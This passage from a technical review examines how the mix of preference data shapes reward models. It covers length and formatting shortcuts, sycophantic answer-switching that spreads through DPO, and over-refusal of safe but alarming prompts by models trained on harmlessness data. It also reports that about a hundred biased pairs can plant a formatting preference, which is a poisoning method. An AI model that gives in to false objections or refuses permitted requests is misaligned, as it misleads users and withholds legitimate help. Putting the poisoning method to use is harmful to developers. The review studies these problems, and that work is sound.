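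The example may not predict how real reward models behave, for two reasons. First, the ratio of the weights approaches its limit very slowly, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, and developers often train reward models for only one to three passes over the data. Second, Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, a standard choice for language models, change which solution training converges to.

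### When the cue stays in its own domain

The example so far gives the model no way to treat length differently in maths and in chat. Suppose it also has a feature that responds to length only in maths, with strength $c$ and its own weight $d$. The margin on a maths pair becomes $b + c\,d$, and the chat margins stay the same. Both $b$ and $d$ can now raise the maths margin, but only $b$ affects chat. The smallest weights that give every pair a margin of at least 1 have

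$$b = \frac{1-c^2}{1+2c^2}, \qquad a = 1+b \qquad (0 \le c \le 1)$$

The last column of the table uses the same new chat pair as before, with a quality gap of 0.4 and a cue gap of −1.

| Strength of the maths-only feature, $c$ | Shared cue weight, $b$ | Quality weight, $a$ | Misjudges cue-opposed chat pairs with a quality gap below | Margin on the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
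| 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.33 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 1.21 | 0.17 | +0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.40 |

When the maths-only feature is as strong as the shared one, the reward model gives the shared one no weight. The model still relies on length in maths, but this shortcut does not reduce its accuracy in chat. When the maths-only feature is half as strong as the shared one, the model uses both. It then ranks the new pair correctly but misranks cue-opposed pairs with a quality gap below one third.

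Learning this separation requires chat pairs in which the chosen response is shorter. Only these pairs penalise the shared weight, because each increase in $b$ forces an increase in $a$. Without them, training would do little to favour the maths-only feature.

Nobody seems to have measured $c$ for an actual cue. It is probably high for a cue that takes a distinctive form in one domain, such as a comment in code, and low for length, which is common to all domains. Larger models may represent such combinations more strongly, which would fit the finding that they handle mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data better.

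### What happens early in training

Reward models rarely train long enough to approach the limit, so how quickly a cue gains weight also matters. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed this speed for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For the simple models in their analysis, the DPO loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, so the results also apply to a linear reward model.

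All margins are close to zero at the start of training, so every pair has about the same influence. The first step therefore changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected responses over the whole mixture. If the cue is more common in chosen responses overall, it gains weight immediately, whatever other features the model could have used. In the example, this happens even when a maths-only feature of strength 1 is available, but the shared cue loses the weight later, as the chat pairs it makes harder to rank come to dominate the loss. A short training run could therefore leave the cue affecting chat pairs when a longer run would not.

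Moya and colleagues also solve for the weights at which training would settle if the margins stayed small. In the version of the example without a maths-only feature, $b/a$ would then equal the share of maths pairs. With 10% maths pairs, the model would misjudge only cue-opposed pairs with a quality gap below 0.1. This solution is only a rough guide, because it gives the chat pairs margins of around 2, which are not small. In the maximum-margin limit, $b/a$ is one half whatever the share, so even a small subset can have a large effect after long enough training.

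Under the same approximation, label noise reduces the weight on the shared cue. If 30% of the maths labels are wrong, the average cue gap in maths falls from 1 to 0.4, so the shared cue gets 40% of the weight it would otherwise have.

Balancing a cue between chosen and rejected responses does not always remove its weight. Moya and colleagues describe a second route, which they call leakage. It occurs when the cue gap averages zero but is correlated with the quality gap. Suppose half the pairs have a quality gap of 2 and a longer chosen response, and the other half have a quality gap of 1 and a shorter chosen response. The average length gap is zero, but their equations give length a weight of $-a/2$. The model learns to penalise length because this raises the margin of the harder pairs, while lowering the margin of pairs where it is already large.

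More data of the same kind does not help either, because it leaves both the average gaps and the correlations unchanged. Moya and colleagues tested the consequences by training a language model with DPO to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and building age were only correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time when this correlation held, 74% when they removed it and 64% when they reversed it.

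Adding ties, which are pairs of nearly equal quality that differ in the irrelevant details and are labeled at random, raised accuracy on the reversed test to 87% and left accuracy on the ordinary test at 92%. This supports the proposed mechanism, since ties give the model no information about quality and only make the irrelevant details less useful for predicting labels. Some ties help more than others, because a tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) added 500 ties to the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model in a similar hotel task. Accuracy on the reversed test was 92% with the ties whose two responses the model scored most differently, and 75% with ties picked at random.

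### How few biased pairs are enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how many biased pairs it takes to give a reward model a new preference. They kept the UltraFeedback pairs with a clear difference in rating and deleted every pair in which a response contained the format they were studying, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same response without it, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model for one pass over the data.

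The test used 200 similar pairs for each format, and the two responses in each pair again differed only in format. A model with no preference would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time.

| Biased pairs added | Chose the version with bold text | Chose the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
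| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Each row shows the effect of adding pairs for one format. The base data had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% at most about 500. For lists, the first 100 or so pairs produced most of the change. For bold text, the first 100 or so changed the figure by only 3.5 points, which could be chance with 200 test pairs, but about 500 brought it to 88%.

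So few biased pairs may have been enough because the rest of the mixture was clean. After the deletions, only the added pairs contained the format, and all of them favoured it. In the invented example, the approximation from Moya and colleagues then gives the cue as much weight as quality, however small the share of biased pairs. With a smaller share, the weight just takes longer to build up, which fits the rise down each column. If the remaining pairs had contained the format equally often on both sides, a 0.7% share of biased pairs would have given a $b/a$ of only 0.007. Deleting every pair with a certain format therefore leaves no pairs to counter a few biased ones that slip through.

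These percentages show how often the model prefers the format, but not how strongly. When two responses are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for bold text decides the outcome. A model could therefore prefer the format 88% of the time and lose almost no accuracy on pairs that differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the added pairs lowered accuracy in maths, code or safety. Their experiment shows that a reward model picks up a cue from very few pairs, but it doesn't show how far the cue spreads, because the added pairs and the test pairs came from the same procedure.

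In their survey, public reward models seem to show the same sensitivity to rare cues. In a mixture of 700,000 pairs from the RLHFlow project, bold text appears in 2.4% of chosen responses and 1.7% of rejected ones. A reward model trained on this data chose the bold version of a response 95.5% of the time. Emojis are slightly more common in the rejected responses, and the model chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time.

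In the survey, one subset may also have changed a reward model's preference for a cue it was not meant to affect. OffsetBias trained the same RLHFlow model further on a mixture that included its own pairs, which target length and similar biases. The model's preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. There was no comparison model trained further on the same mixture without the OffsetBias pairs, so the other data could have caused the rise in list preference.

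Even a weak preference in a reward model can affect a language model trained against it. Zhang and colleagues used their biased reward models to train language models, which then wrote more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger with methods that keep scoring new responses during training than with a single round of DPO. Both formats increased even when the reward model had been trained on the clean mixture.

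### What reward models memorise and what they generalise

The injected pairs were artificial. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examines which cues reward models learn from ordinary human preferences. It compares how models treat a pair when it is in their training data and when it is not. It uses two datasets of conversations in which people rated the responses to their own prompts. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models. The subset of Community Alignment used in the paper has about 137,000 pairs, with all responses from one model.

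For each dataset they trained 25 reward models on different samples of the data. Every pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and absent for the other five. They kept all of a person's pairs together, so that no model could learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to another that was supposed to be unseen. This gives three numbers for each pair:

- **Training memorisation:** the average probability of the correct ranking among models that trained on the pair.
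- **Generalisation:** the same average among models that did not.
- **Counterfactual memorisation:** the first number minus the second.

If models give a pair's correct ranking a probability of 0.9 when trained on that pair and 0.3 when trained without it, the pair's counterfactual memorisation is 0.6. The models can rank such a pair correctly only by remembering it. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, they can rank the pair correctly using what they learned from other data.

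Verhoeven and colleagues then described each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it complies with the request, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They trained a small neural network to predict the three numbers from these features and measured how much each feature contributed. The network's predictions explained between a third and two fifths of the variation in counterfactual memorisation.

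Their first finding is that the reward models memorise easy pairs. The more strongly people preferred the chosen response, the more confidently the models ranked the pair after training on it, but a stronger preference hardly improved their ranking of pairs they had not trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a model would ideally learn a general rule for the easy pairs and memorise the difficult ones. The training loss for PRISM included preference strength, which may explain part of the result. The pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not include preference strength, but there the strength had to be estimated from other users' choices.

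The second finding concerns traces of how the datasets were collected. In PRISM, the most important feature was which language model had written each response. The reward models learned to favour responses from the language models people usually preferred, and did badly on unseen pairs where those models lost. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second recruitment round, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or choice of topics that would explain the gap.

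The third finding is that length and compliance affected the ranking of unseen pairs more than the ranking of training pairs. The models easily ranked new pairs correctly when the chosen response was longer or did what the user asked. When the chosen response was short or a refusal, they often ranked the pair correctly only if they had been trained on it. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest counterfactual memorisation included many with very brief chosen responses, some only one word long.

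This suggests that cue-opposed pairs may do less to correct a shortcut than one would expect, because a model can rank such a pair correctly by memorizing it, without changing its general preference for length. The worked example can show this if each cue-opposed chat pair gets a feature of strength 1 that is active only on that pair. With one such pair in training, the smallest weights are $a=1$ and $b=1$, so the model misranks every new cue-opposed pair with a quality gap below 1. With nine, $a$ rises to 1.8 and the threshold falls to 0.56, because memorizing nine exceptions takes more total weight than relying on quality. A few cue-opposed pairs might therefore have little effect even where a larger number would work.

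All of these findings are associations, as Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not alter the length of any response or remove any feature from the data. The reward models were also small and fairly weak. They had 1 billion parameters, of which training adjusted about 2%, and ranked 63% of unseen pairs correctly on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. A smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely correlated results, which is some reassurance but little evidence about the much larger models now in use. Both datasets consist of conversation, so the results show cues carrying over to unseen pairs of a similar kind, but not that a cue from maths or safety lowers accuracy in chat.

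### A behaviour that spreads through DPO

The clearest demonstration that preference data can change behaviour in an unrelated setting comes from a study of DPO. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked language models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly at first, followed each answer with one of 11 challenges such as "That's wrong!", and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it.

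The preference data contained no examples of a model giving in to a false objection. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn of conversation, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. In half of the data, however, a large Qwen model had written all the chosen responses and a small one had written all the rejected ones. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one.

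To test whether this difference was responsible, Blank and colleagues trained twice on that half alone, once with the original labels and once with chosen and rejected swapped. The rate of giving in was 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the swapped ones. Across 15 pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspect response pairs had little effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

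A reward model might learn a similar preference, since the identity of the model that wrote a response was also the strongest cue in PRISM. But the experiment measured what a language model writes, not how accurately a reward model ranks responses. DPO defines an implicit reward, based on how much more probable training has made a response. Razin and colleagues found that these implicit rewards depend more on a response's exact words than an ordinary reward model's scores do, so DPO and an ordinary reward model may pick up different cues from the same data.

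In the Skywork data, one model wrote both responses in each Magpie pair, so a reward model can't learn to favor one writer over another from those pairs. The other sources include responses from several writers. Counting how often each writer's responses are chosen would show whether a reward model could learn that shortcut from them.

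## Training on helpfulness and harmlessness data together

Helpfulness and harmlessness data are the pair of opposed subsets that researchers have studied longest. The preferred response tends to be the fuller answer in helpfulness data, and a refusal or other reply that avoids the request in harmlessness data. If shortcuts spread between subsets, a reward model trained on both should score full answers too low in ordinary chat, too high for dangerous requests, or both.

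### Varying the mixture

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced HH, a public dataset that later studies of this question reuse. Crowdworkers talked with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and saw two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness part, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful response. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which is then treated as the rejected one in training.

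Bai and colleagues trained reward models of between 13 million and 52 billion parameters on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 pairs, so dataset size cannot explain the differences in results. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50% on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so these models had learned a preference that was systematically wrong on the other data. That preference need not be a shortcut. If someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, the more helpful response is also the more harmful one, so even a perfect judge of helpfulness would do badly on the harmlessness test.

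Training on both kinds of data removed much of the problem, especially for large models. Their average accuracy on the two kinds changed steeply when nearly all the data was of one kind and stayed fairly level at other proportions, so adding a small share of the other kind raised it considerably. Smaller models had a more distinct peak in accuracy and were more sensitive to the exact proportions. Larger models were also less affected by changes in how the losses were weighted. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

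Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may in effect classify the request first and then score the response by the standard for that kind of request. In the worked example of maths and chat, this corresponds to a feature that responds to the cue in only one domain. A separate experiment gives the idea some support. They measured the distance between a prompt's internal representation and those of helpfulness prompts, and used it to pick out harmlessness prompts. Larger models did this better, and the best result was about 0.85 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. However, a reward model must also connect the type of prompt with the type of response, so recognising the prompt is not enough.

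Mixing two kinds of data does not always reduce accuracy. Bai and colleagues also combined the HH data with pairs of article summaries, and large models trained on both did as well on each kind as models trained on that kind alone.

Meta trained two reward models for its 2023 Llama 2 chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. About a tenth of the safety model's training data still consisted of helpfulness pairs, which Meta found particularly improved accuracy where both responses were safe. During reinforcement learning, an explicit rule chose which model's score to use, so neither model had to learn which standard applied. The rule used the safety model's score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was low, and the helpfulness model's score otherwise.

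### What the harmlessness labels reward

Many of the chosen responses in the harmlessness part of HH are poor examples of harmlessness. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) sorted about 4,200 of them, a tenth of that part, into three groups. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or said it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers presumably preferred them because the alternative was worse. Only one person labelled each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the acceptable group would remain small even if many labels were wrong.

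A reward model could therefore predict many of these labels from whether the response engages with the request. Bai and colleagues had already thought that simply saying "I can't answer that" would probably score very well on harmlessness prompts. Some of their early language models, trained against such reward models, recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure.

To measure the effect on language models, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three of them with DPO, first on the helpfulness part alone and then on all of HH. They tested the models with prompts from XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and safe ones that look alarming.

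| Base model | Refused safe prompts: helpfulness data only | Refused safe prompts: all of HH | Refused unsafe prompts: helpfulness data only | Refused unsafe prompts: all of HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the figures include replies that apologise for not understanding.

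Some of the unnecessary refusals depended on words for certain groups of people, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", which are more common in the harmlessness part of HH than in the helpfulness part. GPT-2 Large, trained on all of HH, refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Chehbouni and colleagues removed every pair whose prompt contained any of 50 such terms and trained the models again. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 Large and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose by one percentage point for Pythia. All three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement came from the models refusing less in general. These are language models trained with DPO, and a reward model trained on the same pairs may behave differently.

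### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models on HH, starting from three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a newer family whose largest model has 1.7 billion parameters. From each, they built a helpful-only, a harmless-only and a mixed reward model, using three random seeds for each type, for 54 models in total. They trained the mixed models on the whole dataset, which is about 73% helpfulness data by Chehbouni and colleagues' count.

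Each single-purpose model was tested on held-out HH pairs of its own kind, and the mixed model was tested on both kinds. For every base model, the mixed model's accuracy was below the average of the other two. The gap was between 3.5 and 6.1 points for the five smaller base models and 1.0 point for the largest. The mixed model was trained on all the pairs used to train the other two, so a shortage of data cannot explain its lower accuracy.

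The table shows results for each of the 17 parts of RewardBench, averaged over all base models and seeds. Its last column shows retention, Tanwar and Atanasova's term for the share of items that the mixed model ranks correctly, out of those that at least one single-purpose model ranks correctly.

| Part of RewardBench | Harmless-only accuracy | Helpful-only accuracy | Mixed accuracy | Retention |
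|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 18% | 87% | 88% | 93% |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 16% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| AlpacaEval Length | 38% | 79% | 77% | 81% |
| MT-Bench Easy | 36% | 79% | 72% | 77% |
| MT-Bench Medium | 48% | 65% | 59% | 65% |
| MT-Bench Hard | 49% | 64% | 64% | 68% |
| LLMBar Natural | 44% | 61% | 57% | 63% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 74% | 23% | 21% | 24% |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 65% | 23% | 22% | 26% |
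| LLMBar GPTOut | 64% | 41% | 43% | 48% |
| LLMBar Manual | 65% | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Maths | 48% | 72% | 79% | 85% |
| Do Not Answer | 89% | 11% | 31% | 33% |
| Refusals, dangerous requests | 96% | 0% | 42% | 43% |
| Refusals, offensive requests | 99% | 19% | 87% | 87% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 99% | 12% | 86% | 86% |
| XSTest, should respond | 6% | 91% | 64% | 68% |

The harmless-only models beat the helpful-only ones on the last four parts of LLMBar, where the wrong response is designed to look good. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against deception. This is hard to reconcile with the results on AlpacaEval Easy, where the same models scored answers from Alpaca, a weak 7-billion-parameter model, above those from GPT-4 Turbo more than 80% of the time.

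A simpler explanation fits both results. The helpful-only models may score the response that looks fuller and more engaged higher, while the harmless-only models may score it lower. The helpful-only models would then do well on AlpacaEval, where the fuller response is usually better, and badly on the adversarial LLMBar items, and the harmless-only models would do the reverse. If two reward models ranked every pair in opposite orders, their accuracies would add up to 100%. In the table, the sums for the harmless-only and helpful-only models range from 86% to 119%.

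The mixed models score within about four points of the helpful-only ones on AlpacaEval and LLMBar. A single surface cue would produce this pattern if one subset rewarded it, the other penalized it, and the larger subset determined which the mixed model learned. Tanwar and Atanasova did not measure which feature the models relied on, so the fullness of a response is only a candidate. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy and Hard splits would show how much of the cue is length and formatting.

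The XSTest rows show that the mixed models have learned, at least partly, to switch from preferring answers to preferring refusals when a request looks harmful. A model that always preferred the answer, or always the refusal, would get one row right and the other wrong, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. The sum is 104% for the harmless-only models and 103% for the helpful-only models, but 150% for the mixed models.

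### What retention measures

Average retention across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench was 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that mixed training loses much of what the single-purpose models had learned. But if the two single-purpose models always prefer opposite responses, exactly one of them is right on each two-response item. Retention is then measured over all of these items and equals the mixed model's accuracy on them.

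The real models are close enough to opposites for this to matter. In every row of the table, retention is less than seven points above mixed accuracy. On LLMBar Neighbor, for example, the 24% retention mostly reflects the mixed model's 21% accuracy. The mixed model lost little of what the helpful-only model had learned there, because the helpful-only model was also wrong about most of those items. For complete retention, the mixed model would have to agree with the helpful-only model whenever that model was right and with its opposite whenever it was wrong.

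RewardBench 2 has four responses per prompt, so two opposed models can both be wrong, and retention can differ more from accuracy. On factuality, retention was 40% and the mixed model's accuracy was 27%. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy, however, so the low retention may partly reflect the loss of lucky guesses rather than skill.

The held-out HH pairs are better evidence that mixing the two kinds of data does harm, because each single-purpose model was competent on the kind it was trained on. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the mixed models' scores were more concentrated around zero, even on items they ranked correctly. Bai and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that their mixed reward models were slightly less confident than their accuracy justified.

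### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the cause inside the models. They ranked each reward model's neurons by average activation on its training data and kept the top 10%. About half of the neurons on either the helpful-only or the harmless-only list were on both, compared with about 30% for random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer. But models built from the same base start with the same weights, so neurons that respond to almost any conversation would appear on both lists. Comparing the lists with the base model's most active neurons would show how much of the overlap existed before training.

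Tanwar and Atanasova then set the listed neurons to zero. The harmless-only models lost 12 points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpful-only models lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that these neurons support one objective and inhibit the other.

The accuracy losses show that the neurons matter, since removing random neurons did less damage. The gains are weaker evidence of inhibition, because accuracy moved towards 50% in nearly every part of RewardBench. The harmless-only models, for example, rose from 18% to 35% on AlpacaEval Easy and fell from 99% to 71% on the XSTest prompts that call for a refusal. Any damage that makes scores noisier pulls accuracy towards 50%, which looks like an improvement if a model started below 50%.

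In the mixed models, zeroing the neurons common to both lists lowered performance by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons found on only one list lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The common group is about twice as large as either of the others, which explains some of this difference but probably not all of it.

A final experiment used activation patching, which copied the activations of selected neurons from either the helpful-only or the harmless-only model into the mixed model. Each task scored +1 if the two sources changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

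| Neurons copied | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, for comparison | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| On one list only | +0.38 | +0.03 |
| Random, for comparison | 0.00 | +0.02 |

The opposition is clear on harmlessness tasks and close to zero on helpfulness tasks. Some opposition is expected because the two single-purpose models rank most harmlessness pairs in opposite orders, so any neurons that produce the ranking should push in opposite directions. Tanwar and Atanasova also argue that competition for these neurons lowers the mixed model's accuracy. One could test this by training a mixed model that keeps the two sets of features apart and checking whether it regains the lost accuracy.

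### Pairs that are both safe or both unsafe

Harmlessness data can also make a reward model worse without any helpfulness data in the mixture. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, built a safety reward model from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. One of their sources, PKU-SafeRLHF, has more than 300,000 pairs of responses. In preliminary experiments, adding pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe lowered performance on their own test set, so they kept only the 51,166 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. They read some of the discarded pairs and found that the two responses hardly differed in safety, which may have made the labels noisy.

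These pairs are low-information because their responses barely differ in the quality the label should record. This is the most direct report of such data harming a safety reward model, but it includes no figures for the drop in accuracy. The discarded pairs outnumbered the others by about five to one, so adding them also changed what most of the training data was about. The harm was to safety accuracy, so the result isn't evidence that the harm spreads to another domain.

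Their final mixture probably still had many unsafe–unsafe pairs, because it included 42,393 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH, where Chehbouni and colleagues estimate that about 44% of the chosen responses are harmful. Meta's safety model became better at ranking two safe responses when it trained on some helpfulness data, so the value of safe–safe pairs depends on whether the test includes that task.

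### Conflict of goals or spread shortcut

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict only when they rank the same two responses differently, as they do for the bank robbery. Both favour answering a request for a recipe or an innocent question that contains an alarming word. If a reward model prefers a refusal in these cases, the conflict can't explain the mistake, so such prompts should be used to test whether a shortcut has spread from the harmlessness data.

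The mixed models showed little sign of a shortcut on ordinary chat. They did about as well on AlpacaEval as the helpful-only models, even though a quarter of their data rewarded avoiding the request. On the safe XSTest prompts, accuracy fell from 91% for the helpful-only models to 64% for the mixed models. The 91% overstates how well the helpful-only models judged these prompts, because they preferred the answer to almost any request, but the mixed models were still wrong on more than a third of them.

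Results for the three sizes of SmolLM2 separate this error from the others.

| | 135 million parameters | 360 million | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on held-out HH pairs, in points | 6.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Mixed, refusals of dangerous requests | 15% | 36% | 69% |
| Mixed, XSTest should refuse | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Mixed, XSTest should respond | 66% | 67% | 68% |
| Helpful-only, XSTest should respond | 87% | 91% | 96% |

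Reward models learn from helpfulness data to prefer answers over refusals. The smallest model applies this preference to dangerous requests too, while the largest does so much less. The opposite error, preferring a refusal to a safe request, hardly changes with model size. The largest model trained on both kinds of data almost always prefers a refusal when it should, but it also prefers one for about a third of the safe prompts that look alarming. This error barely shows in the HH average.

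That error is the best candidate here for a shortcut that has spread, although it occurs close to the domain where the model learned it. Adding safe prompts with alarming wording to the harmlessness data, with the answer as the chosen response, would test this explanation. If accuracy then rose on the safe XSTest prompts and held on the unsafe ones, the error would be due to a lack of such pairs and would have little to do with the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

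The experiments used models of 1.7 billion parameters or less, so they don't establish whether the error persists in the reward models that developers use, which are often several times larger. The 52-billion-parameter models of Bai and colleagues performed well when trained on mixtures, but the mixing experiment tested them on HH pairs, where errors on innocent prompts of this kind would barely affect the score. The experiments with small models also don't establish whether harmlessness data damages finer judgement. All three kinds of model scored between 23% and 33% on the factuality and precise instruction-following parts of RewardBench 2, which is close to guessing, so harmlessness data could hardly have lowered their scores.

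## Dataset comparisons and subset ablations beyond safety

Outside safety, most experiments compare whole datasets by training one reward model on each and testing all the models on the same benchmarks. This measures the effect of each dataset on its own, but gives only weak evidence about its effect in a mixture. When the model has to choose between two responses, accuracy slightly above 50% suggests that the training data did not cover the domain, while accuracy clearly below 50% means that the model has learned a preference that is wrong there.

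### Thirty-nine datasets on seven benchmarks

The largest comparison is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the group that built the running example. They trained a reward model on each of 39 open preference datasets and another on all of them together. They used the same procedure as for their own reward models, which start from Llama 3 or Qwen3 models of at most 8 billion parameters and use the Bradley–Terry loss. They did not equalise the sizes of the datasets, some of which have around 10,000 pairs and others hundreds of thousands, and they trained only one model on each.

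Four of the seven test scores come from benchmarks not described so far. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has one part that compares reward models with human votes and another that checks whether they prefer correct answers. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness and includes items with more than two responses. JudgeBench uses hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RMB | PPE human votes | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
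|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B mixture | 84.2 | 66.7 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 66.5 | 69.4 |
| All datasets together | 79.5 | 65.8 | 73.7 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 64.0 | 68.9 |
| RLHFlow mixture with safety | 84.9 | 64.4 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 62.6 | 73.5 | 63.6 | 68.9 |
| RLHFlow mixture without safety | 79.2 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 87.7 | 59.7 | 64.6 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 72.1 | 63.3 | 67.0 |
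| AceCodePair (code) | 80.6 | 63.1 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 59.7 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100K | 74.5 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
| Math-Step-DPO (maths) | 73.8 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 60.2 |
| OffsetBias | 68.5 | 55.3 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 57.7 | 63.5 | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| Magpie Ultra | 68.1 | 40.0 | 52.3 | 57.6 | 55.4 | 58.6 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| HH, harmlessness part | 51.3 | 31.3 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 49.2 | 56.3 | 47.4 | 44.8 |

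The contrast is sharpest for data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The reward model trained on 100,000 of these votes had the highest score of all 40 models on human votes, 69.4%, but scored only 58.4% on RM-Bench, where just five models did worse. The first score is partly due to PPE also taking its human votes from Chatbot Arena.

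The low RM-Bench score could come from a shortcut, but the published figure can't confirm this because it is an average over the three splits. If Arena voters reward length and formatting, a model that learned this preference from them would do worse on RM-Bench's Hard split and better on Easy. A model that scored 86% on Easy, 60% on Normal and 29% on Hard would have almost the same average as one that scored 58% on all three. Liu and colleagues report the splits for finished reward models, and two with similar averages differ widely on Hard. The OffsetBias project's reward model averages 71.3% and scores 56.9% on Hard, while LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B averages 71.0% and scores 45.5% on Hard.

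A lack of safety examples could also explain the low score. RM-Bench has a large safety part, and ordinary Arena conversations probably teach a reward model little about refusals. The two RLHFlow mixtures show how much safety data can matter. Judging by their names, they differ in size by only a few per cent, but the one with safety pairs scored 9.1 points higher on RM-Bench. If RM-Bench's four domains count equally, a rise of about 36 points in safety alone would account for the whole difference.

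The same two mixtures allow a rough check of whether shortcuts learned from the safety pairs affect accuracy elsewhere. PPE correctness and JudgeBench have no safety section, so a shortcut that hurt reasoning should lower scores on both. With the safety pairs, scores were 0.8 points lower on PPE correctness and 2.1 points lower on JudgeBench. But JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so chance could easily account for a 2.1-point difference between single runs.

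The OffsetBias model shows the reverse pattern to the Arena model, scoring 51.3% on human votes and 63.5% on RM-Bench. With no other data to balance its pairs, it may have overcorrected by penalising the features that Arena voters like. A simpler possibility is that the model learned too little about ordinary conversation from about 8,500 short pairs.

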